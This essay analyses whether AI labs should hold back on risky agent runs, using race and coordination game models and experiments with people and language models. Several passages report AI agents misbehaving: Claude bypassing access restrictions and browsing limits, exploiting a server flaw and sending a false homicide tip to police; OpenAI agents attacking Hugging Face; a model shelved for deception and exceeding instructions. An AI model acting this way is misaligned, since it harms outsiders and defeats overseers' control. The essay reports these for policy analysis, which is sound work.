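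In October, Anthropic disclosed four groups of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

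Claude posed as someone with knowledge of an unsolved homicide and sent a false tip through the sensitive form, which belonged to the Philadelphia police. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The police still had to deal with it, and *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that officials met Anthropic's representatives. Anthropic had told the department about the tip on 7 October, two days before publishing its report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

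The police's own spam filter blocked the tip. If the filter had let it through, detectives might have spent time on a false lead in a murder case, and Anthropic would have lost little more than it did. Outsiders lost little partly through luck, so the small loss is weak evidence of how careful Anthropic had been.

Most of the burden on Anthropic itself came after the event, when it had to investigate, notify each agency and brief the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This is a real sacrifice, because these problems appeared on real websites. The suspension also leaves a gap, since it covers only evaluations and some of the actions took place during internal use.

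### Do labs already pay enough?

One objection is that no further restraint is needed, because a lab that harms outsiders already faces bad publicity and possible lawsuits. The summer's events give this some support. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranked the attack among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both made changes without waiting for a court order. OpenAI slowed its research, let outside investigators in and began monitoring the type of test it had left unwatched. Anthropic built a system that, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, blocks attempts to escape a test before they take effect.

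In the invented example, a lab that had to compensate outsiders in full would face a cost of 7 per run instead of 3, so it would do two runs rather than four. That is still one too many, because the lab would not be paying for its rival's losses. If victims could trace only half of all accidents to the lab responsible, the expected cost would be 5 per run, and the lab would do three runs.

Tracing is a serious problem in practice. None of the three organisations that Claude broke into had noticed before Anthropic told them, so they could not have sued or complained. Hugging Face did notice, and might eventually have identified OpenAI, because its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI system. There are probably other cases unknown outside the labs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens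 more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, and wants the companies to log them systematically.

If outsiders rarely detect accidents, a lab's reputation suffers mainly when it looks for problems and publishes what it finds. Anthropic got headlines about a fake murder tip because it checked its records and told the police. A lab that never checked would have avoided those headlines, at least for a while. Bad publicity can therefore discourage labs from checking for incidents and disclosing them, unless they are required to report or outsiders can look, for instance through evaluators embedded in the lab.

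It is also unclear how much a damaged reputation costs. OpenAI's revenue grew quickly over the same summer, though it might have grown faster without the attack. Most of the people harmed were not paying OpenAI customers, and a customer whose own data is safe has little reason to leave. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate both labs, which could add a legal cost.

Reputation and liability probably work best for accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which was large enough to notice but still affordable for OpenAI. They work less well for very small or very large harms. Few people would sue over one false tip or one unpaid fee, even if thousands of such actions added up to a substantial loss. And a lab cannot pay more than it is worth, so once the possible damage exceeds that amount, making it ten times larger does not increase the compensation the lab can expect to pay.

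## Why restraint by one lab alone is costly

A lab that worries about harming outsiders can hold back on its own, without waiting for a lawsuit or a new law. The usual argument against doing so has four premises: rivals will not slow down in response, a lost lead is hard to regain, the lead is worth a great deal, and the danger hardly falls if rivals run the same experiments anyway. If all four are true, a lab that holds back alone gives up a valuable lead and makes almost nobody safer.

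Labs make this argument themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground, and describes its own pause in training as a competitive disadvantage. Labs have an interest in this argument because it gives them an excuse not to act alone and supports rules that would bind their rivals. The argument may still be right, but that interest is a reason to check each premise.

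### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of the trade-off between speed and safety, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

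A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival, so this raises its expected payoff by ε*se*/μ. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = μ/(*en*) and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

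When μ and *e* both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team in a crowded race will probably lose, in which case its lack of precautions does no harm, so it has less reason to be careful.

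Less enmity makes the race safer. If *e* is 0.5 instead of 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five still run a 60% risk. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

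### Being careful alone

Under the same assumptions, the table shows what happens to a team that is careful by itself. There are two teams, A and B, μ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| A is completely safe, B does not adjust | 0.13 | 0.44 | 44% |
| A is completely safe, B adjusts | 0.33 | 0.54 | 12% |
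| Both are completely safe | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |

If A switches to complete safety without B knowing, A's payoff halves but the danger barely falls. A then wins only one race in eight, and the outcome of the other seven depends on B's precautions.

The result changes if A commits openly before B chooses. B can then win with less risk, and its best response is to raise its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82. The chance of disaster drops to 12%, and A does better than it would by racing. B gains even more, so each team would rather the other made the commitment.

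For agent runs, "winning" could mean getting a result first, as in the Navier–Stokes race, and "safety" could mean monitoring, containment and outside review. The model fits only loosely, because it has one race, one winner and one possible disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this disaster is equally bad for every competitor in the model. But an agent run can go wrong even if its lab wins nothing, and the harm may fall mostly on outsiders.

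### What happens as firms enter

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a similar race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

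They find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda says firms take more risks as they "try to outpace one another".

There is also a critical market size above which firms race to achieve AGI even though each expects to lose by succeeding. Below it, a firm can expect to gain. Firms race at a loss because one that drops out still suffers if another causes a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's payoff is −1 if it achieves AGI first and −3 if a rival does, since the danger remains and the prize is gone. A firm that drops out expects −3. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, it expects −2, so it stays, although it would prefer that nobody built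 AGI.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because the firms spend part of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase risk in a market with only a few labs, for example if they met it by cutting back on monitoring.

A single agent run is rarely as valuable or as dangerous as AGI, so these results apply best to the research runs that help a lab build its next model. The results also depend on the details of the economic model. In *Competitively Irresponsible*, Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, found that additional players make a contest less reckless. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be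 an equilibrium. Adding a second lab is therefore harmful in both models, but adding a fifth may not be.

### Whether rivals respond

The best objection to the first premise comes from the AGI model. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down in response, and all of them can end up better off. The competitors don't have to care about safety for this to work. In the table above, B adjusts only because its rival is less aggressive.

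It is difficult for a lab to pause convincingly. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported that some people online suspected the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders could hardly tell whether those suspicions were right. A rival that doubts the pause has no reason to change its plans, and even a rival that believes it may expect it to end within weeks.

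Some competitors also disagree about what the main danger is. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's pause with the view of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the real danger was a few companies controlling AI. Somebody who believes that could see a leading lab's pause as a chance to catch up.

Google's Gemini 4 releases came soon after OpenAI cancelled a model on safety grounds, which fits the premise that rivals will not slow down. But Google had probably been preparing them for months, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a longer commitment. The two formal models cannot settle the question either, because real labs can watch each other and change their minds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes this kind of model as a static game, in which firms make their decisions once and for all.

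### What a lost lead is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently, though he was writing about the United States and China. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* opposes the arms-race argument and quotes him as a leading example of it.

Whether he is right depends largely on how fast AI improves. Suppose two labs follow the same path, and one pauses for six weeks. It stays six weeks behind, but the gap in capability depends on the rate of improvement. If capability, on some invented scale, doubles every six months, the lab that paused has about 85% of its rival's capability. That falls to 73% if capability doubles every three months, and to 38% if it doubles every month. A short pause could therefore leave a lab much further behind in capability if AI starts to speed up its own development.

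However, labs learn from each other. Researchers change jobs, papers spread ideas, and a lab that is behind can avoid mistakes its rival has already made. According to Parekh (2026), a technology writer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei says that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If leads had usually been permanent, the gaps would probably have grown. This is decent evidence about the past, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most of the research.

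The strongest argument for the value of a lead assumes that whoever arrives second gets almost nothing. Tan uses this assumption in *The Suicide Region* to explain why the United States and China are speeding up despite the risk of catastrophe. In ordinary investment theory, waiting makes sense when the outcome is very uncertain, because an investor can learn more before committing money. Waiting loses its appeal if a rival could take the whole prize in the meantime.

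Most agent runs offer no such prize. If OpenAI had come second on Navier–Stokes, it would have received less attention, but it could still have sold its models and used them for research. *Against racing to AGI* argues more broadly that advocates of racing overestimate the private benefits of winning, underestimate the risks and ignore alternatives. The paper is mainly about powerful nations, but its point about benefits also applies to labs. A lab with a few months' lead has to share much of the benefit with its customers if rivals soon offer something similar.

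Rivals are only part of the reason a lab hurries. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into competition with other labs, the fact that others bear part of the danger, and discounting, which means valuing a gain less the later it comes. Even a lab with no competitors would have a reason to hurry, because it would prefer its revenue sooner.

### How much danger one lab can remove

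The premise that one lab's restraint hardly reduces the danger is weakest for ordinary accidents. Suppose three labs each have an independent 10% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is about 27%. If one lab stops its runs and the others continue, the chance falls to 19%, which is still far from safe but nearly a third lower. If OpenAI had not run its July cybersecurity test, its agents would not have attacked Hugging Face, whatever Anthropic was doing.

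One lab's restraint reduces danger less if rivals take over the work. A customer who cannot get a long run from one lab may buy it from another, perhaps one with worse monitoring. How much danger moves to other labs depends on the run. Another lab can easily take on a coding job, but it has little reason to repeat an internal test of somebody else's model.

The premise is more plausible when the danger comes from a capability existing at all. If several labs are a few months from building a model that can break into most company networks, one lab's restraint delays such a model by a few months at most, and not at all if that lab was behind. Even a short delay has some value if defenders use it to fix their software.

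### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). By cancelling it, OpenAI gave up a product designed for the kind of work agent runs involve. But it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so customers still had something new to buy. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released a later version,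 GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap lasted two months at most.

The decision was also partly in OpenAI's own interest. An agent that deceives its user and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and a second incident like the one at Hugging Face would have harmed the company. The case is therefore a poor test of whether a lab will make a sacrifice for others' benefit.

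OpenAI was well behind Anthropic in revenue when it began slowing down that summer. It made $6.7 billion in the second quarter, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and Yicai reported that some shareholders were disappointed. OpenAI's decision suggests that a lab can hold back without being the commercial leader. The full effect on OpenAI may take longer to appear, as Altman said in August that the pause in training would affect later releases rather than the next one.

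### Anthropic's wait and its delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The company had also postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Reuters notes that 14 days is well below the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and sees the gap as a sign of investor pressure on labs (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

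The 14-day wait is a fairly small sacrifice. It applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable, and that research can continue with the old model. If the new model makes research 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait sets researchers back a little over two days. Even if the new model doubled their speed, they would lose only seven days.

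Six weeks without pretraining is a more serious setback. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, those six weeks would use up nearly half its lead. Parekh reports that Amodei himself calls six weeks a lot in such a close race. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and began moving more than 100 others. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the systems that detect misuse, which directly costs it sales.

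Anthropic also benefited from the delay, during which it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Some of that work would have been necessary eventually. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which makes it a better example of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's response to Hugging Face. But he calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them if they prove too burdensome, and its rivals have less reason to rely on them in their own planning.

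### The rise in Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters. This is weak evidence against the idea that restraint is costly, partly because it doesn't include the closing price. The rise also implies a previous close of about $91.50. The shares had been below $83 at some point the week before, so they had already risen at least 10% in a few days, before Amodei published anything. Shares that move this much can easily rise 8% for other reasons.

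To estimate the effect of the news, an analyst would compare the rise with the stock's usual daily movements and with the movements of similar companies' shares that day. It would still be hard to tell which part of the news mattered, because Amodei announced a delay, a pause in releases, a large security effort and a proposal for laws that would also restrict competitors. Investors might have liked the proposed laws and disliked the delay, or they might have feared a longer delay than the one he announced.

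The rise suggests that investors did not see the whole package as a disaster for Anthropic. It can't show whether a rival will use the six weeks to overtake the company, or how investors would react to a 90-day wait. It also doesn't measure safety, since a share price reflects expected profits.

### Exceptions for competitors

Labs' safety rules also address the problem of acting alone. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and check that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

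The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception, and a February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommended for the industry. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. These rules are still changing, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

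Such exceptions assume that once one lab has dropped its safeguards, another careless lab adds little danger. That may be true when anyone can already download an equally dangerous model. It is usually false of agent runs, because two poorly monitored runs are about twice as likely to harm a company like Hugging Face as one. An exception may discourage a lab from dropping its safeguards, because the lab can expect others to follow. But each lab judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are good enough, and a lab that wants to relax its own rules has a reason to judge harshly.

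### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders knew they were joining a race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the decision with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a lab shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push other labs to copy it. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

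If this works, it changes the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a lab got 0 by holding back alone and 1 if both labs ran the experiments. Suppose that whenever only one lab runs them, it loses recruits and customers worth 2 to the lab that holds back. A lab that holds back alone then gets 2, more than the 1 it would get by running them too. A lab that runs them alone gets 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 it would get by holding back too. Each lab therefore does best by holding back, whatever the other does. In this example, any shift worth more than 1 is enough.

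The real shifts among recruits and customers may be smaller. The evidence about recruits is Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious interest in it being believed. Customers do not seem to have punished OpenAI much for the attack on Hugging Face, since its revenue kept growing quickly. Recruits and customers can also reward only what they can see, so they probably do more to encourage publishing a risk report than quietly cancelling a dangerous run. Practices that demand little of a lab should spread more easily than those that demand a lot. A rival can copy a safety test in a few weeks at little expense, but copying a six-week delay means giving up six weeks.

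Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. It works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He adds that a company behind the leader still has some influence, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

In Armstrong and colleagues' example with μ and *e* set to 1, adding a third team that behaves like the other two raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. An unusually careful third team could lower it instead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Anthropic would have to play the cautious project's role while also needing revenue and a place near the front of the field. Each long delay makes its caution more believable, but if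 rivals overtake it in the meantime, they have less reason to follow its example.

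## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: what kind of game the labs are in

A lab that sees a rival hold back may do the same, exploit the rival's restraint or carry on as before. Its best choice depends mainly on how it ranks four outcomes: only it runs the experiments, neither lab does, both do, or only the rival does. Different rankings produce different games, and an agreement that works in one game can fail in another.

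### What each game requires of an agreement

| Game | A lab's ranking, from best to worst | Equilibria | What an agreement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | run alone, both hold back, both run, hold back alone | both run | enforcement |
| Stag hunt | both hold back, run alone, both run, hold back alone | both hold back, or both run | reassurance |
| Chicken | run alone, both hold back, hold back alone, both run | one runs and the other holds back | a decision about who yields |

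In a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone cannot sustain an agreement, so the agreement has to change the payoffs. In the original example of two labs, breaking the agreement raised a lab's payoff from 3 to 4, so a penalty of more than 1 would deter it if the penalty was certain. If rivals caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be more than 2.

In the stag hunt version, running alone is worth only 2, compared with 3 when both labs hold back. A lab that is sure its rival will hold back has no reason to cheat, so the agreement mainly has to reassure each lab about the other. The labs don't need to be certain. If a lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability *x*, it expects 3*x* from holding back and 2*x* + (1 − *x*) from running, so it should hold back whenever *x* is more than one-half.

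Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Both labs running is now the worst outcome, perhaps because two accidents at once would bring a crackdown that neither lab could survive. Suppose each lab gets −2 if both run, while the other payoffs stay at 4, 3 and 0. A lab does best to hold back if it expects its rival to run, since 0 is more than −2, and to run if it expects its rival to hold back. Each would like the other to yield. In another equilibrium, each lab runs with probability one-third, so both run one time in nine.

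In a game of chicken, an agreement has to settle who yields, for example by having the labs take turns. A bare promise to hold back can make matters worse, because the rival then knows it can safely go ahead. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw this in *GT-HARMBENCH*, which gave language models 1,535 written scenarios based on simple games. In the chicken scenarios, the two sides crashed 6% of the time without communication, 26% when they could exchange messages first, and 38% when they could sign contracts, because models often went straight once they learned the other side would swerve. Across all the games, the most effective remedy was a mediator who privately advised each side.

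In "Racing to the Precipice" by Armstrong and colleagues, the choice of whether to commit openly to complete safety is also a game of chicken. Each team would rather commit than have nobody commit, but it gains more if the other team commits instead.

A verbal description of a situation often fits several games. Cobben and colleagues had a language model sort the entries in a large catalogue of AI risks, and found 604 that involved several parties making strategic choices. On average, each of these fitted about three of the six games considered. They told the model to be inclusive, which raises that average, but the ambiguity is real. "Both labs would be safer if both slowed down" is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Telling them apart takes numbers, or at least a firm view about whether a lab does better by racing or by slowing down when the other lab slows down.

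### One race, four games

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a race between two companies in which the numbers are known. In each round, each company chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development moves a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development moves it 1.5. Each company earns 1 point in a round if both are safe and 2 points if both are unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, every round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasts nine rounds on average.

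The company that has gone further at the end wins 100 points, or the two split the prize if they are level. A winner that has played unsafe may then lose everything it earned to a setback. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds it played unsafe multiplied by *p*, the maximum risk. A setback does not reduce the other company's points.

If both companies are always safe, they tie, and each expects 9 × 1 + 50 = 59 points. If one is always safe and the other always unsafe, the safe company loses the race and gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, while its rival earns 9 × 2.4 + 100 = 121.6 and keeps it with probability 1 − *p*. If both are always unsafe, they tie and earn 9 × 2 + 50 = 68 each, and each keeps its points with probability 1 − *p*.

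| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6(1 − *p*) | 68(1 − *p*) |

Both companies playing safe is an equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is at least about 0.515. Both playing unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − *p*) ≥ 5.4, which holds when *p* is at most about 0.921. The companies could gain from an agreement if they are better off both safe than both unsafe. This requires 59 > 68(1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is above about 0.132.

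| Maximum risk *p* | Equilibria | Game |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.132 | both unsafe | deadlock |
| 0.132 to 0.515 | both unsafe | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | both safe, or both unsafe | stag hunt |
| above 0.921 | both safe | harmony |

The companies have no reason to make an agreement in deadlock, where both prefer racing together to holding back together, or in harmony, where each does best by playing safe whatever the other does. The game is never chicken, because the risk *p* would have to be below 0.515 for exploiting a safe rival to be worthwhile and above 0.921 for yielding to an unsafe one to be worthwhile.

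Only the risk changes across the table. Han and colleagues found something similar in *To regulate or not* (2019), which used an earlier version of the race. They found that what is good for each company conflicts with what is good for everyone only under specific conditions, and that in some long races society does better if companies take more risks.

In the stag hunt range, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. When *p* = 0.7, unsafe play earns 36.48 against a safe rival and 20.4 against an unsafe one. In a large population of companies that meet in pairs and tend to copy whatever earns more, a safe company expects to earn 59*x* + 5.4(1 − *x*) and an unsafe one 36.48*x* + 20.4(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of companies that are safe. These payoffs are equal when *x* = 15/37.52, or about 40%. If more than 40% of companies are safe, safe play earns more and spreads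 until they all are, while below 40% unsafe play takes over in the same way.

With only two labs, *x* can be read as one lab's confidence that the other will play safe. The confidence it needs to play safe itself falls quickly as the danger grows, from about 68% when *p* is 0.6 to 40% at 0.7 and 3% at 0.9. A lab that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the chance at 50%, should play safe once *p* is above about 0.66.

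These thresholds assume that companies never react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han also consider companies that start either safe or unsafe and then copy their rival's last move. With these strategies added, always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they studied (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9). In a nine-round race at *p* = 0.7, a company that is unsafe only in the first round beats an always-safe rival by half a step and expects about 102 points instead of 59, because a single unsafe round carries little risk. At 0.6, where the simple table has a safe equilibrium, only unsafe play remains in equilibrium. At 0.9, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy. Safe play therefore depends on companies being able to respond to a small early breach in later rounds.

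### How people played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han ran the race online with participants from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant acted as a company competing against a stranger and chose between options labelled SAFE and UNSAFE. In every round they could see both sides' previous moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The prize of 100 points was worth £2.

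The pairs played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the two researchers registered predictions that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, after people had not behaved as the original model predicted.

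From the second round on, people chose unsafe 64% of the time at 10% risk and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. At 90% risk, they chose unsafe this often even though two players who were always unsafe could expect only 6.8 points each (about 14 pence), compared with 59 points each (£1.18) for two who were always safe.

The rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of what a player would do. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. A player's own previous move predicted little once the analysis took the rival's into account. Players who opened with an unsafe move also tended to play unsafe later.

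Being behind had a weaker effect than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. But among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

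All of these findings about rivals and position come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after their registered predictions had failed, and they describe associations rather than causes. The experiment also had no group that developed the technology alone, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition and how much to the fact that unsafe development paid more in every round.

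How players respond to rivals still matters for an agreement. If they answer one unsafe move with another, a single breach can set off a series of them, even among players who would rather be safe. The same habit can also help an agreement hold, since players tended to answer safe moves with safe ones.

### How language models played it

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) put seven language models through the same race in August 2026, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The human figure was 56%, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

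GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but for different reasons. In a statistical model that predicted people's choices, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. No other feature of the race predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on how far ahead or behind it was, and those of two of the Gemini models depended most on the maximum risk. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in nearly every decision at low risk and almost none at high risk, a sharp switch that is closer to what the theory predicts than anything people did.

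People also varied far more than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the records of the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. The human players showed all eleven, while nearly every race by the two Claude models fell into just two of them. When the prompt described a company's executive as very tolerant of risk instead of very cautious, the models' share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk made almost no difference to that share.

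Only the two small OpenAI models played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither became steadily more reckless as companies were added, but the payoffs also changed and the prompts got longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of companies. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing the unsafe option 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. This pattern reversed when the prompt described a risk-tolerant executive. Pham and colleagues suspect that reckless players had moved into the lead because unsafe play is faster.

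It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do better, but a sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model understood the game.

Models' choices also depend on how a game is presented. When Cobben and colleagues gave models a prisoner's dilemma as bare payoffs, the models chose the self-interested option about 91% of the time. In realistic stories with payoffs ranked in the same order, they cooperated 47% of the time. Simulations in which language models run the labs are therefore a poor guide to what real labs would do, because changing the wording can alter the result more than changing the level of danger.

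### What counts as unsafe in an agent run

In the experiment, unsafe development is faster, earns more and carries more risk. The closest match among agent runs is one with fewer safeguards, such as a cybersecurity test without monitors, or one that starts before an outside reviewer has finished. The safe choice is then the same run with the safeguards in place. Someone who favours a pause might count every large run as unsafe, but then the safe choice is to run nothing, which probably earns a lab much less than safe play earns in the game.

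Labs seem to respond to rivals' moves, as the participants did. But the participants always saw what their rival had done, while OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes run because of a false rumour.

The setback in the game is harder to match to anything real, because *p* is the chance of losing everything. After its attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI lost two weeks of some of its training and had to do a great deal of work, but the company survived. If a lab had a 50% chance of an accident that lost it 5% of its earnings, its average loss would be the same as in a game with *p* = 0.025. That is well inside the deadlock range, where two labs would rather race together than hold back together. The heads of several labs say they want everyone to slow down. If they mean it, they are presumably counting dangers much larger than what a lab itself would lose in an ordinary accident.

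The loser in the game also runs no risk of losing its points, however reckless it was, which is why copying does so well at 90% risk. A company that starts safe and then copies an always-unsafe rival finishes half a step behind, so in a nine-round race it is certain to keep its 16.6 points, while two always-unsafe companies racing each other expect 6.8 each. A real agent that breaks out of a test can do just as much damage when its lab is in second place.

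The prize of 100 points is also large compared with what companies earn along the way, whereas most agent runs bring their lab nothing like a winner-takes-all reward. A smaller prize would do little to encourage safe play, though. With a prize of 20 points, safe play would become an equilibrium at a risk of about 0.54, slightly higher than before, because unsafe development would still earn more in every round.

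*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds a much larger effect of the contest itself. In its model, labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on research, and removing the contest closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination. But the model leaves out revenue from customers to isolate the incentive to develop faster. The size of the effect also depends on how sensitive labs are to the contest, which the paper sets by assuming that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research. If a large part of the reward for a risky run is ordinary revenue, making first place less valuable will slow labs down less than this result suggests.

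More labs also make reassurance harder. Suppose a lab would hold back if it were 40% sure that a single rival would too, as at *p* = 0.7. With four rivals, any one of which could take the prize, it has to be 40% sure that all four will hold back. If it treats their choices as independent and trusts them equally, it needs to be about 80% sure of each.

### Why observers name different games

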